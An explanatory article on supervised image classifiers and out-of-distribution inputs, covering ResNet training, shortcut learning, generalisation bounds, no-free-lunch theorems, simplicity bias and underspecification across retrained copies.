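# How much control engineers keep over trained systems that meet inputs outside their training data

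## How supervised training works and what it means to control the result

Supervised training is the usual way to build systems that sort photographs, transcribe speech or look for disease in a scan. Engineers collect examples, label each one with the answer they want, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, until its outputs match those answers. The rule that leads from a photograph to the word "cow" is whatever the weights compute, and nobody writes it down. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a supervised learning algorithm as a function that takes a dataset and returns another function, the trained model.

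After release, people give the model inputs that no engineer has checked. How much control the engineers still have depends on how much of the model's behavior training has fixed and on how control is defined.

### One classifier, from labelled images to release

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes image classifiers built at Microsoft. They are a convenient example because their design, called ResNet, became a standard point of comparison and their training is well documented. The team used 1.28 million training photographs from ImageNet, a public collection, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. They also fixed an architecture, meaning the number of layers of calculation and the way each layer uses the output of the one before. In the 50-layer version, processing one image takes about 3.8 billion multiply-and-add operations. The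 architecture determines where the weights go but not their values, which are random when training starts.

Each step begins with a prediction. The program crops a 224-by-224-pixel square from a training photograph, say of a zebra, and the model returns 1,000 probabilities, one per category. While the weights are still random, the probability for "zebra" is about one in a thousand.

A loss function then turns the gap between prediction and label into a number. The common choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A probability of 0.001 for "zebra" costs 6.9, a probability of 0.2 costs 1.6, and 0.9 costs only 0.1. Training aims to make the average of this cost small:

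L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here n is the number of training examples, and i runs from 1 to n. The i-th image is xᵢ and its label is yᵢ. θ (theta) stands for all the weights, f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's output for that image with those weights, and ℓ is the loss on that one example. Σ adds up the losses, and L(θ) is their average. Peyré (2025), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the sum instead of the average, which changes only the scale.

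Next comes the gradient step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − τ ∇L(θₜ)

The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the average loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The program moves each weight in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to the step size τ (tau). Computing the gradient over all 1.28 million images at every step would be slow, so the program estimates it from a small random batch. Kaiming He and colleagues used batches of 256, started with a step size of 0.1, and divided it by ten whenever the error stopped falling. They took up to 600,000 steps, which amounts to processing about 154 million images, or 120 passes through the collection.

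The formula for L(θ) uses only the n training examples. He et al. added a small penalty on large weights, but that doesn't involve any other images either. The training procedure therefore never measured what the model does with a photograph from outside the training set.

Testing on held-out data is a partial remedy. Kaiming He and colleagues kept 50,000 labelled images out of training and ran the finished models on them; the 34-layer ResNet's top choice of label was wrong for 25.03% of them. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a more careful split into three parts: training data, validation data for choosing between versions, and test data that engineers don't use until the end. The test data is kept separate because choosing the version that scores best on a set of images in effect fits the model to those images too. Even a clean test estimates only the error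 on data distributed like the data already collected. After release, the model handles live inputs, often with nobody monitoring it.

### What the engineers set and what the procedure sets

*Sufficiency of the learning process*, University of York guidance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, distinguishes the weights, which training finds, from the hyperparameters, which engineers choose. Engineers train the model, validate it, adjust the hyperparameters and train again. According to the guidance, there is no clear consensus on how to make these adjustments. Engineers use initial values from a software package, advice from the literature, and trial and error.

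These settings matter a good deal. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) changed the training recipe but kept the 50-layer ResNet architecture, apart from one small adjustment that was already common.

| What engineers set | Original recipe | Recipe A1 of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet training images, with random crops and flips | The same images, with further distortions and blends of several images |
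| Labels | One of 1,000 categories per image | The same categories; a blended image counts as showing every category mixed into it |
| Architecture | 50-layer ResNet | 50-layer ResNet |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy, a separate yes-or-no loss for each category |
| Stopping point | 90 passes | 600 passes |
| Correct first label on held-out images | 75.3% | 80.4% |

The point at which training stops can decide which model the engineers end up with. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained classifiers on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and saved two models from each experiment, one that scored best on camera sites used in training and one that scored best on a new site.

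The table omits the weights because the training procedure sets them, and the weights determine the rule. Engineers cannot choose a rule directly, even when they know the architecture can represent it. Kaiming He and colleagues compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and using the spare ones to pass their input along unchanged, but it did worse, even on the training images. The team then added connections that carry a layer's input around it, which cut the 34-layer network's error on held-out images from 28.54% to 25.03% without adding any weights. These connections changed which weights training arrived at, but the team still did not choose the weights themselves.

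### Frozen weights and continuing learning

Most of the classifiers above are frozen: training stops, and the weights stay as they are. A crop of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255, so the number of possible inputs is a figure more than 362,000 digits long. Frozen weights fix the output for every one of them at the same moment, including all the images that nobody has taken yet. (Some systems add a random choice at the end. There the weights fix the probabilities.)

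So a model's behaviour can be fully determined and still unforeseen. An engineer can find the output for a particular photograph by running the model, but usually does not have the photograph in advance or know that photographs of that kind will turn up.

Other systems keep learning while in use, such as a spam filter that adjusts its weights every time a user marks a message. A test of such a filter applies to the weights it had at the time, and its users now supply some of the training data, which engineers would otherwise choose. A frozen model's test results stay true for the inputs tested, but conditions can change after its release. Freiesleben and Grote point out that the inputs reaching a released model can change over time and that the model's own predictions can change them, as when loan applicants make small transactions to raise a credit score.

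A frozen model that its maker replaces from time to time falls between the two. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidance for medical devices that follow this pattern. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), a manufacturer can have planned modifications authorised as part of its first application, which may suit devices designed to evolve. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August 2025 version also sets out when a modification still requires a new submission.

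### Cows on grass

Suppose engineers want a system to tell cows from camels, and they gather 500 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 500 of camels, all on sand. The training distribution is the range and mix of inputs these examples came from. It includes photographs of other cows in other pastures. A photograph of a cow on a beach is a shifted input, meaning one that differs in kind from the training distribution. Papers call such inputs "out of distribution".

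At least two rules fit the examples, one based on the animal's shape and the other on whether the ground is green. Both classify all 1,000 training photographs correctly, and both score perfectly on a held-out test from the same source, because the cows there also stand on grass. For a cow on a beach, the shape rule gives "cow" and the green-ground rule gives "camel". The green-ground rule is a shortcut, meaning that it works on the training distribution by using a feature unrelated to the intended task. If 20 of the 500 cows had stood on sand, the shortcut would have scored 980 out of 1,000, and the errors would have tended to push training towards the shape rule or a third rule that happens to classify those 20 photographs correctly.

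The cow is the stock example in this literature, but there is less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. Beery and colleagues put three photographs through Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "Cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "No Person", "Water", "Beach", "Outdoors" and "Seashore". For a third picture, also by the sea, the closest label to "Cow" was "Mammal". Three pictures can illustrate a problem, but they don't measure it or prove that the service relied on grass to recognise cows. The version with camels, in which a network reduces its error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) does show a trained classifier that recognises a cow on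 grass but does poorly with a cow at home.

In a toy experiment reported in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but did no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the category, so it must have been relying on position.

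Larger models still have this problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that models that answer questions about images may rely on the background when the object is missing or ambiguous.

Generalisation is what a trained model does on inputs outside its training examples, whether or not anyone wants the result. By that definition, the network that answers "camel" on the beach has generalised, and quite consistently. Geirhos and colleagues likewise describe such failures as generalisation in an unintended direction, so the difficulty for engineers is steering generalisation in the direction they intend.

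When two rules fit the training data equally well, which one is learned depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some rules rather than others that fit the same examples. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a simple example in which a high-degree polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, is fitted to points on a straight line. Many choices of coefficients produce a curve that passes through every point, but most of these curves swing up and down between the points. Suppose training also adds a penalty of γʲwⱼ² for the coefficient on xʲ, with γ greater than 1. A coefficient of a given size is then penalized more on each higher power, so the straight line becomes the fit with the lowest penalty, and training settles on it.

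The engineer wrote that preference in, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) observes that nobody explicitly designed the learning algorithm in deep networks to have the bias it has. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports the hypothesis that gradient-based training tends towards the simpler functions among those that fit the training data. If so, this tendency can harm as well as help, since "green ground" is presumably a simpler rule for identifying cows than "cow-shaped". *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) counts shortcuts among the cases where the preference for simplicity does harm, and describes a way to alter it by changing the activation functions, the small non-linear operations inside each layer.

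Geirhos and colleagues trace the bias to four things that engineers choose: architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method. For example, a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut with the stars and moons, because it applies the same small filters all over the image. But Geirhos and colleagues concede that it is usually hard to tell which solutions an architecture favours, so engineers can choose a bias without knowing what it is.

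### Shaping, foresight and correction

Control over a trained system has three parts. Shaping is influencing what the system will do, foresight is knowing it in advance, and correction is changing it afterwards. Engineers can have some of these without the others when they work with trained models. People tend to treat the three as one, perhaps because they mostly occur together with a kettle or a bicycle.

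Wightman and colleagues controlled their model through shaping. Their training recipe raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, a net gain of about 2,550 images out of 50,000, but they couldn't tell from the recipe which ones. They developed it by trying many variations and keeping what worked. The longest version worked best for the 50-layer ResNet, but a version half as long did better on another architecture, ViT-B, which they learned only by training it. If they had then put the model on a device that accepts no updates, shaping would have been their only form of control.

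An engineer may also be able to predict a system's failures without being able to correct them. Suppose a hospital engineer tests a licensed scan-reading device and finds that it fails on images from one portable machine. The engineer can now predict those failures, but had no part in training the model and cannot change its weights. The manufacturer may not be able to fix the problem immediately either, if the repair falls outside the changes the FDA has authorised.

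Engineers can also sometimes predict how often a model will fail without being able to predict which inputs it will fail on. In the wildlife-camera experiments, the classifier mislabelled 19.06% of images from sites used in training and 41.04% from new sites in the same region. Cropping the images to the animal lowered these rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new sites was still more than twice as high. Beery and colleagues also tried a training method meant to make a model ignore differences between sites, which didn't help. Anyone setting up a camera at a new site in that region could expect the error rate to roughly double, but couldn't say which animals the model would mislabel. Measuring error this way also requires a task with right answers. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which presents a method for finding unanticipated associations in models that handle both images and text, argues that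 earlier detection work looks for groups of data on which a model does badly at a defined task, and so doesn't help when no task has been defined.

An engineer can correct a model without having trained it or predicted its failure. Suppose an engineer inherits a classifier, and a user reports that it labelled a photograph of an empty meadow "cow". One repair is to suppress the label whenever a separate program finds no animal in the picture, which leaves the weights unchanged. The other is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, in this case empty meadows. Fine-tuning changes weights that also affect how the model labels other photographs, so it may change answers nobody had complained about. Both repairs come after the user has received the wrong label, because correction starts from a failure that someone noticed.

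Of the elements of control, the training procedure most directly weakens engineers' ability to predict a system's behavior. Repeating the same training can produce a different model that scores equally well on the held-out test but behaves differently on other inputs. Researchers call this underspecification.

### Hand-written programs surprise their authors too

Programmers, like engineers who train models, can fail to foresee what their programs will do. For example, a common way to find the midpoint between two whole numbers is to add them and halve the sum. In a language such as Java, whose standard whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647, this works for years on small values. But with 1,500,000,000 and 1,600,000,000, the sum exceeds the limit and wraps around to a negative number, which gives a midpoint of −597,483,648. The code fixed that output when it was written, just as frozen weights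 fix a model's outputs, but the programmer may never have thought of it.

When the midpoint program fails unexpectedly, its programmer can read the faulty line, see why it fails and rewrite it, usually without disturbing anything else. The programmer wrote that line for a reason that is still clear from the code. An engineer can't correct a ResNet this way, because it has millions of weights and no one chose the value of any single weight for a reason.

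Suppose a hand-written program answers "cow" when more than 40% of the pixels are green and "camel" otherwise. Its author can predict that it will mislabel a cow on a beach. A large network may compute much the same thing without anybody knowing it. But a trained model can also be as easy to understand as the program. Suppose training sets just two weights, w and b, in the rule "cow if wg + b is above zero", where g is the share of green pixels. If training returns w = 10 and b = −4, the threshold is g = 0.4, the same as in the hand-written program, and an engineer can work it out from the weights in a few seconds. Large programs, meanwhile, have more lines than any one person has read. The difference between written and trained systems is therefore one of degree, which matters to the old dispute over whether the makers of learning machines are responsible for what those machines do.

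## What mathematical theory guarantees about new inputs

An engineer who cannot read a large model's rule from its weights can still use the held-out test to measure how often the rule gives a wrong answer. A short argument from probability theory then turns the result into a guarantee about inputs nobody has checked.

### The margin of error on a held-out test

Suppose a finished classifier has an unknown error rate p, the probability that it mislabels a photograph drawn at random from the training distribution. The engineers run it on n held-out photographs. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the classifier mislabels the i-th photograph and 0 otherwise. The average of the Xᵢ, written X̄, is the measured error rate, and the engineers want to know how far it can be from p.

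Take overestimates first. X̄ exceeds p by at least ε when the sum Σ(Xᵢ − p) is at least nε. For any positive number s, that is the same as exp(sΣ(Xᵢ − p)) being at least exp(snε). A positive quantity reaches a given level with a probability no greater than its average divided by that level. Because the photographs are independent of one another, the average of the exponential is a product of n factors, one per photograph, and each factor is at most exp(s²/8) for a quantity that stays between 0 and 1. Therefore

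Pr(X̄ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(ns²/8 − snε)

The right-hand side is lowest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Underestimates obey the same limit, and adding the two gives Hoeffding's inequality for a held-out test:

Pr(|X̄ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 for 95% confidence and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 photographs, this is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the classifier mislabels 800 of them, the engineers can put its error rate on the training distribution between 6.6% and 9.4%, using a method whose range excludes the true rate at most one time in twenty.

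The inequality does not depend on the number of weights, so it holds for a model of any size, and the engineers need not understand the model at all. But the margin shrinks slowly as they add test photographs. They need 40,000 photographs to halve it and about 1.8 million to reduce it to 0.1 points. They must also choose the final model before they test it. If they try 100 versions on the same 10,000 photographs and keep the best, they have to divide the 5% risk among the versions, and the margin widens from 1.4 to 2.0 points.

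The more serious condition is that new inputs come from the same distribution as the test photographs. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* describes this as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. A classifier might recognise every cow on grass and miss every cow on sand. If 3% of the cows in the training distribution stand on sand, a large held-out test will correctly put its error on cows near 3%. For a customer on the coast, where 60% of the cows stand on sand, that error will be 60%. This is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality, which covers only the original mix.

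Freiesleben and Grote separate a model's performance under training conditions from its robustness, which they define as stability under some change. They argue that anyone claiming robustness must specify the kind of change, its range and a tolerance, so somebody could check a claim such as "robust to a new camera, within two percentage points".

### Six labelled bowls out of eight

For inputs outside the training distribution, engineers have only the labelled examples to go on, and examples alone do not settle the answer. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, show why with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or odourless, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind "tasty" or "not tasty", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose a learning algorithm receives the correct labels for six kinds,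 all of them "not tasty", and the two kinds left over are the hot, bright ones. Four rules fit all six labels:

| Unlabelled bowl | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, bright, odourless | not tasty | not tasty | tasty | tasty |
| Hot, bright, smelly | not tasty | tasty | not tasty | tasty |

For each bowl, two of the four rules give one answer and two give the other. Whatever pair of answers the algorithm gives, one rule makes both right, two make one right, and one makes both wrong, so the algorithm's average error over the four rules is one half. An algorithm that predicts the next bowl will be bad, like the last six, has the same average error as one that predicts it will be good.

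Every further unlabelled input doubles the number of rules that fit. For an image classifier, nearly all possible inputs are unlabelled.

### The no-free-lunch theorem and its average

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result for off-training-set error, the error rate on inputs that do not occur among the training examples. Loosely stated, for any two learning algorithms A and B, A has the lower expected off-training-set error on as many possible labellings of the world as B does. With two labels, every algorithm's error averages one half over all labellings, the same as tossing a coin. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for k labels, in which the average is (k − 1)/k, or 99.9% for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet.

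The average gives every possible labelling the same weight, including the vast majority in which the labels of unseen inputs are unrelated to those of seen ones. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of two scientists choosing from the same list of algorithms. One uses cross-validation, which tests each algorithm on examples held back from its training, and keeps the algorithm with the lowest error. The other runs the same tests but keeps the algorithm with the highest error. Averaged over all labellings, the two scientists do equally well. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine any scientist preferring the second method, but points out that the usual preference for the first rests on an assumption about which problems occur in the world, and that nobody has formalised this assumption.

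Critics have mostly attacked the equal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse an objection from the 1990s that learning is by definition impossible in a world where all labellings are equally likely, since each unseen label stays fifty-fifty however many examples came before it. Wolpert argued early on that the equal weighting is the typical case because other weightings could favour either algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument assumes an equal weighting of the weightings themselves, which Wolpert still has to justify. By 2020 Wolpert was describing the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions, and he denied that the theorems are an argument for assuming it.

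A weaker statement avoids the dispute because it does not assume that all labellings are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. If an algorithm's error averages one half over all labellings, at least one labelling must give it an error of one half or more, and another algorithm that always returns that labelling makes no mistakes there.

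Every training method therefore needs an inductive bias, and that bias will be wrong for some tasks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take as input both the data and a class of candidate rules that somebody chose. Theory can then guarantee that the algorithm comes close to the best rule in that class, but whether the class contains a good rule for the task depends on the choice that person made.

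### Compressible data and simple rules

The main reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that real tasks are nothing like a uniform random draw from all possible labellings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that outputs a given piece of data. Random data rarely have a short program. Only about one in 500,000 strings of a given length can have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

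Real labels compress much better than random ones. If two people both have a set of images and a trained network, one can send the other the correct labels by sending corrections to the network's predictions. The correction for a label to which the network gave probability q takes about −log₂ q bits. Goldblum and colleagues added the total size of these corrections to the size of the compressed network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The sum was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly, which rules out random labels with very high confidence.

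Experiments suggest that neural networks also favor simple patterns. Convolutional networks designed for photographs were trained on tables of data, such as records of airline delays, reshaped into images. They still learned the correct labels more readily than random ones. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences that a short formula could generate, and larger versions of it did so more strongly. Even untrained GPT models with random weights showed the same preference.

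Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured how strong the bias towards simple rules has to be. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with their complexity, so a method that picked at random among the rules that fit the training data would almost always return a complicated one. In networks learning rules with yes-or-no inputs, they found a bias towards simple rules that exactly cancels this growth. They varied this bias by changing the architecture, and could accurately predict from the bias and the data how often training would arrive at each kind of rule.

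Simplicity also enters a guarantee. If a program of K bits can describe the trained model, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on the training distribution is at most

training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With 50,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and a model that compresses to 5,000 bits, the margin is 18.6 percentage points, which is loose but needs no held-out test. For a model with a million 32-bit weights stored without compression, the margin is about 1,490 points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

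*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* disputes how much of this amounts to an explanation. The older theory rested on a theorem that if the class of rules an algorithm can choose from has limited capacity, meaning that it cannot fit arbitrary labels, then low error on the training examples implies low error on the training distribution. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues randomly relabeled the photographs in a standard collection and found that ordinary networks could fit those labels almost perfectly too. The networks' capacity is therefore not limited in the sense the theorem requires, yet the same networks do well on new photographs when trained on real labels.

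Newer accounts rely on the simplicity of the single rule that training returns, but the paper finds no comparable theorem for them. A rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and a bound like the one above is tight only when the rules that fit the data happen to be compressible, which is an assumption about the task. The paper considers several grounds for that assumption. The world might be simple, people might make the data simple by how they select and organise it, or the assumption might hold only in certain fields, such as photographs. If the data is simple partly because people selected it, the assumption is weakest for inputs that reach a released model without anyone having selected them.

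### Whether the simple rule is the intended one

Even if training settles on the simplest rule that fits the data, this helps engineers only if that rule is the one they wanted. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that for hard problems it usually isn't. Evolution took millions of years to solve problems such as vision, so a trivial rule that appears to solve one, even on held-out data, is probably a shortcut. The paper therefore trains a deliberately small network on the data and treats the network's success as a sign that a shortcut is available.

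Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out when each kind of rule should win. They treat training as a search for the cheapest description of the labels. A rule costs L bits to describe, plus c bits for each of N examples to record what the rule leaves uncertain:

total cost = L + N × c

Say a colour rule takes 200 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per label, while a shape rule takes 1,200 bits and leaves 0.3. The colour rule needs fewer bits in total below 5,000 examples, and the shape rule needs fewer above that.

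The researchers tested this idea on images of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into those below five and those above. In the first set-up, the digit's colour matched the label often enough to serve as a shortcut. In the second, a small watermark at the edge of the image predicted the label better than the digit did, but networks had to memorise many separate patterns to use it. The researchers trained networks on different amounts of data and checked which feature each one relied on, for instance by shuffling the colours and measuring how much accuracy fell. With more data, networks in the first set-up switched from colour to shape, while those in the second switched from shape to the watermark and became less reliable on images without it. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

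In the earlier example, if every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the rule based on the ground and the rule based on the animal leave equally little uncertainty. If the ground rule is shorter, the formula therefore favors it at any N. Another million photographs from the same pastures would not help, but a few of cows on sand would.

The prediction requires knowing the candidate rules. Marty and colleagues measured each rule's complexity by training a separate network on data in which they had scrambled every other feature, which they could do because they had put the features there themselves. Their candidate rules also use entirely separate features, while real networks blend several and shift between them gradually. The results are less clear for ordinary photographs. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) distinguishes the role of simplicity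 bias by type of image task and does not conclude that it helps with images in general.

### A bound on error after a shift

Some theory does address shifted inputs directly. The best-known result is in *A theory of learning from different domains* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), and it limits the error of a model h in a new setting T, given its error in the old setting S. With probability at least 1 − δ,

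ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂ + 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m) + λ

The bound applies to yes-or-no classification. Its terms refer to a class of rules that includes h, such as everything one architecture can compute.

| Term | Meaning | What an engineer needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_S(h) | The model's error rate in the old setting | Labelled examples from the old setting |
| ½ d̂ | How differently two rules in the class can disagree: the largest gap between their rates of disagreement in the old and new settings, estimated from samples | Unlabelled inputs from both settings |
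| The square-root term | An allowance for estimating that gap from only m inputs per setting; v is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way | The sample size, v and a choice of δ |
| λ | The lowest total error, old setting plus new, that any single rule in the class achieves | Labelled examples from both settings |

Engineers cannot find λ without labels from the new setting. Suppose two people receive the same mix of email, 30% of it newsletters, and only one of them regards newsletters as spam. The unlabelled messages look identical, so the estimated gap is zero. But any single rule must be wrong about the newsletters for one of the two people, which makes λ 0.3, and a filter that is perfect for the first person is wrong about 30% of the second person's mail. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled data to estimate λ accurately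 would not need to adapt the old model.

The other terms also cause problems in practice. Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, training classifiers to recognise praise or complaint in reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchenware and testing them on reviews of clothing. They assumed that λ was negligible, which is plausible when reviewers praise novels and coats in mostly the same words. They estimated the distance between each product type and clothing by training another classifier to tell the two kinds of review apart, since reviews that are easier to tell apart are more distant. Classifiers trained on more distant product types made more errors on clothing, as the theory predicts, but the bounds' numerical values were useless. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. The square-root term, which they left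 out, would have been about 9.7 with 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind.

A modest number of labelled examples from the new setting can help more. In one calculation with values close to those of the review data, having about 3,130 such examples made it best to ignore the old data, however much of it there was.

More recent work tries to avoid using data from the new setting. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, score a medical image model by comparing its outputs for two chest X-rays of the same patient with its outputs for X-rays of different patients. The score is high when outputs vary little within a patient and a lot between patients. They derive a bound on the error after a shift, but it assumes that each image's correct label stays the same, that the shift stays within a fixed limit, and that small changes to an image cause only small changes in the output. Someone has to supply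 that limit, because the size of the shift can't be determined from the original data.

The score was better at ranking models. Across 44 chest X-ray models, its ranking correlated with the ranking by performance at 0.844 to 0.855 on three outside collections, but at only 0.311 on a fourth that covered pneumonia alone. These correlations come from measurement, and they help an engineer choose between models but don't give the chosen model's error rate.

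The bound of Ben-David and colleagues holds for every rule in the class at once, which limits what it can show about any one of them. The shape rule and the green-ground rule both make no errors in the old setting, so they never disagree there. They always disagree in a new setting of cows on sand and camels on grass, so the gap is 1. The shape rule is right in both settings, so λ is 0. Leaving aside the allowance for sampling, the bound for either rule is 0 + 1 + 0, an error rate of at most 100%.

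The green-ground rule mislabels every photograph in the new setting, so no theorem can guarantee a lower error from those three quantities alone. The shape rule mislabels none, but the bound depends on the model only through its error in the old setting, which is the same for both rules. Engineers need experiments to find out which rule a particular training run produced, and retrained copies of the same model can follow different rules.

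## Experiments that repeat the same training run

Engineers can run the same training recipe twice to find out how much of a model's behaviour the recipe determines. A training program uses random numbers to set the starting weights, order the examples, and crop and flip each photograph. A single number, the seed, determines all of these random numbers. Engineers can train a second model with a different seed but the same data, architecture, loss and stopping point, then compare the two models on inputs that differ from the training data.

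When engineers train two models that differ only in their random seed, they have no reason to prefer one seed to another. If the models answer differently, the engineers' decisions can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both runs.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

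### Underspecification and conflicts in the data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues generalized such findings in their account of underspecification, in which retrained models score equally on the held-out test but behave differently on other inputs.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic forecast without a neural network. Each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. If it is 0.1, then β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both fit the counts. Under the standard equations, the first pair leads to a peak with about 1.5% of the population infected at once, and the second to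 a peak of 30%. In their simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D where the fitting procedure happened to start.

A model can also fail because the wrong rule predicts the labels in the data better than the intended one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink reflects the doctors' examination and may add information missing from the rest of the photograph, so the model with the lowest held-out error has to use it. Every retrained copy would then fail in the same way on unmarked skin, and engineers would have to give up some held-out accuracy to prevent it. In underspecification, by contrast, a model that follows the intended rule scores as well as the others, and whether training produces it is partly luck.

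### Fifty copies of one classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained the 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger ResNet pretrained on a much bigger image collection. All 30 started from the same pretrained weights but differed in their fine-tuning seeds and in the initial values of the new weights.

The team tested the models on ImageNet's held-out images, damaged at the benchmark's highest intensity, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

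| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the accuracies on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart, even though their accuracies on undamaged images are nearly identical. Within each group, a copy's accuracy on undamaged images had no clear relation to its accuracy on any kind of damaged image. The larger model was far more accurate on damaged images, and its copies varied less than the ResNets on pixelated ones. But they varied more than the ResNets on images with altered contrast, so scale and extra data didn't eliminate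 the variation between copies.

Equally good models would still show some spread in accuracy, because every test has a limited number of images. If a model's errors on different images were independent, a test of 50,000 images would give a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points at 75.9% accuracy and 0.18 points at 19.7%. The spread on undamaged images is within that limit, but the spread on pixelated images is 13 times the limit.

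In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 1,000 copies of an 18-layer ResNet and subtracted the variation in accuracy that independent errors would produce. The remaining variation, which reflects real differences in quality between copies, had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ImageNet and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, one of three shifted test sets he used. Engineers therefore lose almost no average accuracy on ordinary inputs by leaving the random seed to chance. In a related experiment with 60,000 copies of a small classifier, the quarter that did best on one half of a test set beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half. Jordan could not explain why real differences appear when the inputs shift.

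### Which images the copies disagree about

Average accuracy on ObjectNet varied little. The standard deviation was 0.2 points, which is more than chance would readily produce, according to a test by D'Amour and colleagues. Still, an engineer who had measured one ResNet could predict another's average to within about a point. Individual answers varied more. Two ResNets gave different labels to 24.5% of ImageNet photographs from the object classes that also appear in ObjectNet, and to 50.9% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%.

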